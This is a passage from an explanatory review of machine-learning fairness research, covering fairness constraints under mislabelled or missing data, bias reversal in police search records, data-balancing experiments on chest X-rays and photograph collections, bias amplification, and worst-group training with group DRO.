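The proof shows why these two comparisons are enough. In any pair of rules that satisfies the constraint, a group's rule may both reject some people whom the best classifier accepts and accept some whom it rejects. Undoing both deviations in the right proportion then lowers the error without changing the true positive rate. The remaining deviation is in one direction only, and the constraint makes it equally large in both groups. As it grows, the number of errors changes linearly from the best classifier to rejecting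 everyone or accepting everyone, so the minimum is at one of those two ends.

If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for every distortion of these kinds, even if labellers misrecord nearly all of group B's positives. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) proves by a different method that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

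### Why other constraints and reweighting succeed less widely

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Missing positives do not change these rates, so equalised odds recovers the best classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity. But when good workers are mislabelled as poor, those the best classifier accepts count as false positives. Its apparent false positive rate rises to 42% in group B, compared with 33% in group A, so equalised odds rules out this classifier.

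Demographic parity compares acceptance rates, and missing records change those rates. The best classifier accepts half of group A but only 500 of the 1,200 people left in group B's records, so it fails the constraint. Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the best classifier under mislabelling either, but this does not follow from their model, because mislabelling removes nobody and the best classifier still accepts half of each group. Sharma and Deshpande derive exact conditions under which demographic parity works. These also cover missing records, because Sharma and Deshpande measure acceptance over the original applicants, whereas Blum and Stangl measure it over the people who remain in the records. An employer who kept every CV but lost some of the outcomes could measure acceptance over all applicants.

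Reweighting can repair either distortion when it occurs alone. The employer gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until positives are as common as in group A. The weight needed is three when workers are missing and two when they are mislabelled. The promising half then has a weighted count of 600 good to 300 poor in the first case and 800 to 500 in the second, so the lowest-error rule accepts it again. Unlike equal opportunity, reweighting works however large group B is.

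But reweighting can fail when two distortions offset each other. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of each group is positive and the best classifier makes no errors. Of 800 people in group B, 200 are positive. If labellers mark half of these as negative and two-thirds of the true negatives are missing from the data, the records contain 100 positives and 300 negatives. A quarter of the records are positive, as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet half of the people the best classifier accepts are now labelled negative, and with slightly more mislabelling, rejecting everyone in group B would give the lowest error on the recorded data. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier here.

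### What happens when the assumptions fail

Equal opportunity cannot lead to a classifier that violates it, and the best classifier often does when base rates differ, as the hospital's did.

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) used simulated data to measure how well a model constrained to satisfy equalised odds recovered the best classifier. A fifth of the people belonged to group B, 40% of that group's positives were missing from the data, and the best classifier had an error rate of 40%. The constrained model recovered the best classifier when that classifier accepted half of each group. When the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the two agreed on only 42% of group B on average, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

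The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In the simulation with equal base rates, a constrained model with seven parameters agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. These figures are averages over all amounts of missing data. Even with 3,000 examples, a model without the constraint did better when no more than a fifth of group B's positives were missing. The constraint may therefore make a model worse when the dataset is small and the distortion is mild.

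Sharma and Deshpande let the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half, instead of assuming that errors are evenly spread. They prove recovery under the same inequalities, with this limit in place of η. They still assume equal base rates and treat equal true positive rates as a consequence, but this does not always follow. Suppose the best classifier accepts half of each group and errs on 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rates are 90% and 60%, so the constraint excludes the best classifier. Equal true positive rates must therefore be a separate assumption of the theorem. This agrees with simulations by Akpinar and colleagues, in which the constrained model's decisions in group B moved away from the best classifier's as the groups' error rates diverged.

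Two further results by Sharma and Deshpande apply to data of any shape. The first covers classifiers that may abstain from uncertain cases for a fixed penalty. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, a constrained model trained on the biased records will match it on those cases, provided the same inequalities hold. The second covers any class of models whose best member satisfies equal opportunity and stays best after small changes to the data. It requires group B's positives and negatives to go missing at nearly the same rate, so it does not cover the severe distortions in the employer's records.

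The direction of the mislabelling matters too. Blum and Stangl's labellers only turn positives into negatives, so everyone recorded as a good worker really is one. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, allow errors in both directions in one group. Suppose half of each group are good workers, and a single rule accepts 90% of good workers and 10% of poor ones in both. If 30% of group B's labels are wrong in each direction, 30% of the people recorded as good workers there are poor ones. The rule appears to accept 66% of good workers in group B (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%) and 90% in group A, although it treats the groups identically. With such labels, a rule that ignores the group can satisfy equal opportunity only by accepting good and poor workers equally often, which makes it useless.

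Wang and colleagues produced a similar failure with census data on income by flipping 30% of women's labels. Imposing equal opportunity brought the true positive rates for men and women within two percentage points. Among men, whose labels were accurate, the false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% and accuracy fell from 80% to 73%. Accuracy for women also fell, from 92% to 88%.

### When prejudice makes a model favour its victims

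Prejudice can also determine whose outcomes enter the records. The police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer searches that person. Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that in such cases more prejudice against a group can make a model more favourable to that group.

Suppose white and Black pedestrians look the same in the records, and half of each group behave nervously, which officers notice but do not write down. Half of the nervous people and a tenth of the calm ones carry contraband, so the true rate is 30% in both groups. Officers search white pedestrians only if they judge the chance of contraband to be at least 40%, so they search only the nervous ones. Because of prejudice, they use a lower threshold for Black pedestrians, low enough that they search them all. The predictions of a model trained on these records then depend on which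 label its designers choose.

| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, after training only on people whom officers searched | 50% | 30% |
| Whether an officer searches the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether a search finds contraband, counting people without a search as "no" | 25% | 30% |

A model trained on search results overestimates the risk for white pedestrians, because its data contain only the nervous ones. Its estimate for Black pedestrians is correct. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. They prove that as officers become more prejudiced, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians falls or stays the same, while the prediction for white pedestrians does not change. With either of the other labels, greater prejudice raises the predicted risk for Black pedestrians or leaves it unchanged. The same prejudiced searches can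 therefore help or harm Black pedestrians, depending on the label and on whether people who were not searched stay in the training set. Rambachan and Roth note that automated hiring systems commonly predict the past human decision, which passes the prejudice on.

Bias reversal also occurs when prejudice leads to fewer records of the group it targets. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired tend to be stronger in ways that their CVs do not show. A model trained on employees' performance will overestimate the productivity of Black applicants, and an employer who relies on it will hire more of them.

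The effect requires officers or managers to act on information that the records lack. The outcomes must also be accurate, so the theorem does not cover officers who plant evidence or ignore it. The model must have race as a feature or reconstruct it from other features; otherwise, the effect may go in either direction. The theorem compares different degrees of prejudice and does not establish that any resulting model is fair.

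Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information and deleted selected searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while models trained on the other two labels placed more. The features were real, but the researchers invented the rule for deleting searches, so the simulation supports the mechanism but does not show how often it operates in police data.

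### Why every repair needs outside information

Each repair relies on knowing something about how the records were distorted. In Blum and Stangl's model, equal opportunity works because the recorded positives are a representative sample of the true ones, and reweighting works because the base rates are equal. Researchers cannot establish either fact from the records.

In the hospital example, suppose group B's records show illness in 30% of patients with a high marker and 5% of those with a low one. These records may be accurate. But if doctors overlooked half the illness at both marker levels, the true risks are 60% and 10%. If they overlooked two-thirds, the true risks are 90% and 15%. All three possibilities produce the same records, however many patients the hospital adds. Any objective computed from those records therefore has the same optimum in all three cases, and the predicted risks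 can be right in at most one of them. The same limit applies to a proxy label, such as the cost of care used in place of the need for care.

The records do rule out some explanations. If doctors overlook illness equally often at both marker levels, they cannot miss more than 70% of it, because the true risk for a high marker would then exceed 100%. The two groups in the hospital therefore cannot have equal base rates, because doctors would have had to miss 75% of the illness in group B to record a rate of 7.5% when the true rate was 30%, the same as group A's.

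*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) identifies the assumptions under which the records do determine the true risks. The labels must be mostly correct on average, and neither class may be a mixture of the other class and something else. Roughly, the second assumption means that some kinds of patient must be certain to be ill and others certain to be healthy. Under these assumptions, the only solution is the one with the most mislabelling that the records allow. For group B, that would be a risk of 100% with a high marker and 0% with a low one. If the true risks are 60% and 10%, no kind of patient is certain to be ill or healthy, so the second assumption fails and this solution is badly wrong.

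If the hospital knows how often labels are wrong, it can correct the loss. Wang and colleagues combine the losses for the two possible labels so that the average over the noisy labels equals the loss for the true label. Suppose doctors miss half of all illness and never diagnose it falsely. The hospital then uses twice the loss for "ill" minus the loss for "healthy" for each patient recorded as ill, and the usual loss for everyone else. Half of the truly ill patients are recorded as ill and half as healthy, so their average loss is exactly the loss for "ill". Wang and colleagues also estimate the error rates from the noisy data, which requires further assumptions of the kind Blanchard and colleagues describe.

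Evidence from outside the records can sometimes support an assumption. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Wang and colleagues cite research that found similar rates of illegal drug use and sale across races, although in some American states Black men entered prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. This supports the assumption for drug offences but not for other crimes.

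Without such evidence, researchers can calculate how much a conclusion depends on the assumed errors. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) for tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. In two criminal-justice datasets, they found that assuming even a small difference between the groups in how well arrests reflect offences could cast doubt on a finding about whether the tool was racially biased. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes this as one of the earliest such analyses in fairness research.

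## Experiments that change the data and keep the objective

To measure how much the data affect a real model's bias, researchers train the same network with the same loss on different sets of examples and compare its errors across groups. They often use chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them along with each patient's diagnoses and sex.

### Varying the share of women in chest X-rays

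Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a network to recognise 14 chest diseases. They set the share of training images from women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Every split of their main collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 48,568 images, and the male and female parts held the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the base rates could explain a difference. They used 20 random splits and confirmed the pattern with two other network designs and with a second collection, CheXpert, at 27,147 images per split.

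The measure was the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse also held. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, its AUC, averaged over the diseases, was significantly lower than after balanced training. Networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex.

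Larrazabal and colleagues take the last result as a sign that diverse data add information. It would fit equally well if the network learns little from more images of one sex after seeing many thousands of them. Under either explanation, they detected no loss in performance for the majority when the data were balanced. The evidence that the minority lost performance from imbalance is stronger than the evidence for how much it lost, because a small difference can be statistically significant and the 20 splits are not independent, since they reuse the same patients.

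Balancing the number of men and women in the training data has not always closed the performance gap between them. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that women's chest X-rays can be harder to read, even for radiologists, because the shadow of the breast may hide part of the lung. If anatomy caused the gap, more images of women might not remove it. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, examined this explanation on NIH and CheXpert images and rejected it. They concluded that the gaps came mainly from factors specific to each dataset, including but not limited to the imbalance between the sexes.

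Results from other kinds of images are mixed. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a performance gap in women's favour that remained even though the researchers had balanced the training data by age and sex. In dermatology, fine-tuning on diverse images closed a performance gap between lighter and darker skin, according to the review in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025).

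### Why a balanced dataset can still produce a biased model

A stricter repair is to balance the data so that as many men as women appear with each labelled object or activity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried this on COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with objects such as plates, and imSitu, a collection labelled with activities such as cooking.

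Wang and colleagues measured how well a second network, the attacker, could guess a person's gender from the labels alone. The attacker saw equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. They then measured how well it could guess gender from the model's predictions. Because the model makes mistakes, they added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the predictions. Their measure of bias amplification is the difference between the attacker's success rates on the predictions and on these altered labels.

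| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| From labels with random errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| From the model's predictions | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

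Balancing removed nearly all trace of gender from the labels, but amplification did not fall. On COCO, though, the attacker's success at inferring gender from the model's predictions dropped by seven points. Balancing also left only about a quarter of the COCO images, and mean average precision, a standard score for this kind of labelling, fell from 58 to 48.

Some of the amplification may be an artefact of the measure. The attacker saw the model's predictions as numerical scores but the labels only as yes or no, and scores hold more information. This would inflate the figures for both the original and the balanced data, so it does not explain why balancing failed to lower them.

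Wang and colleagues' explanation is that photographs contain unlabelled things that correlate with gender, such as children in pictures of cooking. As an invented illustration, a dataset might contain 200 photographs of women and 200 of men, with half of each group cooking. Children appear beside 60 of the 100 women who are cooking and 40 of the 100 men who are, and beside 30 of the other women and 10 of the other men. A child is then a useful sign of cooking, because 100 of the 140 photographs with a child show it. A model that relies only on this sign labels 45% of the women and 25% of the men as cooking, although the true figure is 50% for both.

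Balancing the children as well would fix the problem in this example. But a real dataset has endlessly many such features, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object. Even the categories that researchers do balance can be too crude. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) scores faces by how strongly they belong to each ethnic category, and finds that a dataset with equal numbers of people per category can still be unbalanced on those scores.

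### When more data help and when they do not

Whether extra examples help a group depends on why the model errs on it. Chen and colleagues split group differences in error into the effects of the model class ("bias", in the statistical sense), of unstable estimates ("variance") and of noise. This split also indicates a remedy for each. Suppose a hospital's model predicts how many days patients will stay, and its average squared error divides as follows.

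| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Gap | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 5 | 4 | More records |
| Bias | 1 | 3 | 2 | A model class that fits group B better |
| Noise | 6 | 9 | 3 | New features that predict group B's stays |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 9 | |

With ten times as many records from the same patient population, variance typically falls to about a tenth, so the gap would shrink from 9 to 5.4. Adding even more records could not bring it below 5. A more flexible model might remove the 2 points of bias, although flexible models usually need more records to keep their variance down. The last 3 points would remain until the hospital recorded something new, such as whether a patient has help at home.

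Chen and colleagues looked for these effects in 32,561 census records. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. They fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to unlimited data, where they estimated gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The model trained on four-fifths of the records already had gaps of 6 and 8 points, so more records of the same kind would slightly narrow the gap in false negatives but not the gap in false positives. They caution that the end point of such a curve is hard to estimate.

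Noise probably accounts for much of what remains. Comparing similar people gives an estimated unavoidable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. To find where new features would help most, Chen and colleagues searched for clusters of people with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest splitting that occupation into narrower categories.

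These diagnoses have limits. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples, but noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which nobody has, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) also shows that errors in the features flatten the line a regression fits, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average. Predictions for a group far from that average are then systematically wrong, and adding more records with the same measurement error does not correct them.

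A group's share of the data is a poor guide to its error rate. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3% of the patients and white patients made up 71%. In a set of book reviews, by contrast, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors, and the fitted curves suggested that adding reviews of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

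### Giving engineers better or worse data

Each of these experiments applies one fixed training procedure to every dataset, but engineers at work look at their data and adapt. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) let about 400 machine-learning engineers do so in a randomised trial. Roughly four-fifths were students at a university bootcamp, who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from the biographical details in a job application.

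The scores came from an OECD survey that tested the skills of a representative sample of adults. Cowgill and colleagues therefore knew the true scores of the kinds of people a biased training set leaves out. They ran every program on 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions, and on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

One randomly chosen group of engineers received representative training data. The other three groups received a flawed set, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe in the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, as a "dataset of convenience". It contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, and the selection worked against women. One of these three groups received no help, another received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last received the reminder and a short guide to correcting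 for unrepresentative samples. Within every group, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua also planned to vary the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance, but it barely reduced their bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. Most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

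Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But men's errors tended to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's side of the 2020 argument, but it only loosely tests the effect of training objectives. Cowgill and colleagues varied the engineers' incentives and let them choose their own loss functions. All the engineers had an incentive to predict accurately for a representative population, but none had an incentive to equalise errors between groups. The estimate also depends on how badly the researchers had skewed the flawed data, since a milder skew would have caused less bias. The guide cited methods that weight training examples, so an engineer who followed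 it could correct for unrepresentative data by changing the objective.

### Balancing, filtering and synthesising data since 2025

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic recent test. They applied Larrazabal and colleagues' design to chest X-rays, photographs of skin, online comments and an artificial set of coloured digits, and tested many more attributes, including age, ethnicity, the angle of an X-ray and the source of an image. For each attribute they built 11 training sets of equal size, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In the main experiments they retrained only the last layer of a model already trained on part of the data, nine times for each setting.

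Raising a subgroup's share of the training data from none to all changed accuracy on that subgroup by anywhere from nothing to about 14 points. Accuracy on older patients' chest X-rays was the same whether the last layer had trained only on older patients or on none. Accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had no images from that source. Alloula and colleagues then tried to predict which subgroups would benefit from a larger share. Rarity in the original data, poor initial performance and a small number of positive cases did not consistently predict which ones would.

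A better predictor was how differently the model represented the subgroups internally. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer computes the answer from them. If images of ill men and ill women produce nearly the same numbers, and images of healthy men and healthy women do too, a last layer fitted to men will also work for women. In the coloured-digit experiment, for example, the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. A network can ignore a digit's colour, so the share of red digits hardly affected accuracy. But it has to recognise the digit itself, so accuracy on low digits dropped sharply when they were scarce.

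Alloula and colleagues prove that changing the subgroups' shares of the training data can change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Here ε is the largest difference between subgroups, among people with the same label, in the probability that the model's internal representation of a person falls in any given set. If ε is 2 percentage points and overall accuracy changes by 1, no subgroup's accuracy can change by more than 5 points. When the subgroups have equal base rates, the bound holds because each model's accuracy on a subgroup is within ε of its overall accuracy.

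They also tested two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray angle or procedure type raised subgroup accuracy by about 3 points.

This does not refute Larrazabal and colleagues, who retrained every layer of their network. When Alloula and colleagues did the same, or trained from scratch, subgroup shares affected the results in the same pattern, but up to ten times as strongly. Balance between the sexes probably matters more when a hospital trains its own network than when it adapts a large one already trained on data from both sexes. Alloula and colleagues add that their groupings were coarse. A model may be insensitive to the share of white patients in its training data and still depend on the share of a particular minority.

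Filtering data can increase bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The models covered 26 datasets and 55 architectures. The researchers ran 26 tests of associations, such as whether a model places European American names closer to pleasant words than it places African American names. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of the associations best, and architecture hardly mattered. Where developers had used a neural network to select high-quality training pairs, the association score was about 0.6 standard deviations higher than for baseline datasets. The study compared existing models and did not assign datasets at random, so other differences between development teams may account for part of this increase.

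Synthetic images can balance a dataset without discarding any of it. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) lists 25,141 training examples from white men but only 1,221 from Asian women in MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) introduces a generator of X-rays for chosen combinations of age, sex and race. Its developers trained classifiers in 48 settings, some with synthetic images in the hospital's own proportions and others with roughly equal numbers for every combination. Compared with images from an earlier generator, the new ones raised the median AUC in all ten sex, race and age groups, including those that had previously scored lowest. Because this result compares two generators, it is stronger evidence that better images help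 every group than that balancing the data helps.

The recent results therefore confirm that training data can create a gap between groups. They also confirm Wang and colleagues' finding that including equal numbers from each group often fails to remove such a gap. They give less support to balancing medical datasets by sex as a general rule.

### How the effect of the data can depend on the objective

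An experiment that holds the objective fixed measures the effect of the data under that objective only. In the earlier example of one prediction for two groups, balancing the data changes the best prediction under squared error but not under an objective that minimises the worse-off group's error. Whether an experimenter blamed the data for the bias would therefore depend on which objective they used.

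The same thing happened on a small scale in Alloula and colleagues' work. They added a penalty to the original training loss to pull the subgroups' internal representations together, which reduced the separation by about 13%. Without the penalty, accuracy rose by 1 point as a subgroup's share of the training data went from 0% to 100%. With it, accuracy did not rise. *MultiFair* (2025) reports something similar for a medical classifier whose training method already corrects for differences between groups. Balancing the groups by gender or race, by repeating or discarding examples, left the results about the same. The comparison is loose because the researchers also balanced the test data.

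Ghate and colleagues could not have detected an effect of the objective, since all CLIP models learn by the same basic method of pulling matching images and captions together and pushing others apart. Their finding that the dataset matters most therefore ranks only the factors that varied. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) address this limitation more explicitly in *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models*. After the PULSE exchange, they built one generative model that redraws a face in the style of different datasets, and collections of celebrity photographs gave faces more make-up and fewer wrinkles. They warn, however, that their objective, which tries to cover all the data, may favour average-looking faces, whereas generators like the one in PULSE are prone to mode collapse.

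The decision rule can also matter. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to using one decision threshold for everyone. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within the test group, so a training set that gives men and women equal AUCs may still leave them with unequal error rates once a hospital applies a single threshold.

Only an experiment that varies both the data and the objective can separate their effects. Wang and colleagues balanced the data and also added a loss term that penalises the model when another network can predict gender from the model's internal representation. The table gives the resulting amplification in points.

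| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| Loss with the added term | 4.57 | 2.51 | 6.63 | 4.64 |

Balancing the data slightly increased amplification with the ordinary loss, but lowered it by about 2 points on both collections when the loss included the added term. Changing the objective had a much larger effect than changing the data, but the comparison favoured the objective because the added term penalises almost exactly what the attacker measures.

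## Experiments that change the objective or the learning method and keep the data

### When a model amplifies an imbalance in its data

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured bias amplification on COCO and imSitu, the photograph collections that balancing failed to fix. They trained a model to name the activity in an imSitu photograph and fill in its roles, such as who is cooking. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training set but only 16% in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training set, and 7 points higher where that gender already had more than 70%. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

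The model outputs the single description that scores best for each photograph. Like the hospital's cut-off, this can turn a probable answer into a certain one. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in half of the pictures and impossible to tell in the rest. A model that is right about the clear pictures and answers "woman" for all the others would report men in 16.5% of all the pictures. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many pictures were unclear, so this only illustrates how the gap could arise. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can amplify bias when the features are less informative about the answer than the base rate is. In that case, any remedy makes the classifier less accurate.

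Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions of trained models without changing the models or their training data. They required the predicted share of men for each activity to stay within 5 points of the share in the training set. Their algorithm predicts labels for every photograph, lowers the scores of the overpredicted gender wherever an activity breaks the requirement, and predicts again, up to 100 times. The predicted share of men among cooks rose from 16% to 20%. On the test photographs, amplification fell by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the target was the training set's ratio, so even matching it exactly would have left women as two-thirds of the predicted cooks.

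The measure treats an activity as biased towards men whenever men are more than half of those doing it. If men are 70% of the people in a collection and 60% of the cooks, cooking is associated with women, yet a model that raised men's share of the cooks to 65% would count as amplifying a bias towards men. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticise the measure for ignoring base rates and for mixing different kinds of amplification, and they propose a replacement.

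Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used that replacement in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* to find out when amplification occurs. They took small pictures of clothes or everyday objects, randomly divided the kinds of object into a positive and a negative class, and inverted the colours of some pictures to create two groups, inverted and normal. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. They trained every network on log loss.

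The networks amplified the bias only when inversion was related to the class. Amplification generally grew as that relation strengthened, until the relation was nearly perfect. Networks of medium depth and width amplified the bias least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can use it along with the object to make their answers more confident.

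Amplification also varied during training: it was strongest early on, declined as the networks learned to recognise objects, and rose slightly at the end. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the kind of object was the group, early training weakened the association instead. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The networks began to amplify the bias once the group picture was more visible.

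The comparisons of size and training time used the same loss and data, so the optimum of the loss cannot explain the differences, which came from what a network could represent and how far its training had gone. The parameter penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy. However, colour inversion is easier to see than most differences between people, and amplification may be weaker for groups that are harder to recognise.

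### Training for the worst-off group

A more direct experiment is to train a model to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on two image collections in which the label usually coincides with an irrelevant feature. They made the first, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, but 184 show a landbird on water and 56 a waterbird on land. In the second, a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

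Each combination of label and background, or of label and gender, counts as a group. The method, called group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, looks for the model that minimises

max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*),

where *L*(*g*) is the average loss in group *g*. The maximum equals the largest weighted average of the group losses that any set of weights can produce, because the largest average puts all the weight on the worst group. Training can therefore adjust weights and model in turn:

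1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group and an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce ℓ, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1 and there are four groups, one with a loss of 2 and three with a loss of 0.1. If each group came up once per round and the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the worst group's weight would rise from 25% to 69%. In practice, training lowers that group's loss, and the weights settle when the losses are about equal.

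The table gives accuracy on new images. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. "Strong penalty" means that the training objective heavily penalizes large parameters, and "best settings" means the settings that did best on separate validation images.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
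| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, best settings | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal group weights, best settings | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO, best settings | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

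With the best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 points on CelebA, and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 and 2 points, respectively. The training images were the same, so this is strong evidence that the objective can change a group-level bias.

Fixed weights that count every group equally did nearly as well as group DRO on images, but they did not help on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal weights and 77.7% with group DRO.

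Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, training with some set of fixed group weights gives the same model as group DRO. For neural networks there may be no such weights. Suppose only three models are possible. One has a loss of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, another has 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 in both. Under any fixed weights, at least one of the first two models has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, while the compromise has 0.6, so no fixed weights select the compromise. Group DRO selects it because its worst group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other two.

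### Why worst-group training needed strong regularisation

With the usual penalty, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, for the same reason that fixed weights lose their effect in large networks. The networks fitted nearly every training image, including those of blond men, so a model that was nearly optimal for the average loss was also nearly optimal for the worst group's loss. The models did poorly on the worst group only when tested on new images.

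Sagawa and colleagues strengthened regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. They raised the penalty on large parameters a thousandfold for CelebA and ten thousandfold for Waterbirds, so the networks got some training images wrong. Training accuracy on the worst-classified CelebA group was then only 40% with ordinary training, compared with 93% with group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

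The CelebA results show why it can be impossible to say how much of an improvement came from each of two changes. The new objective, group DRO, changed worst-group accuracy by 0 points on its own, and the strong penalty alone lowered it by 3, but the two together raised it by 46. A researcher who tested group DRO only with the usual settings would have concluded that the objective didn't matter.

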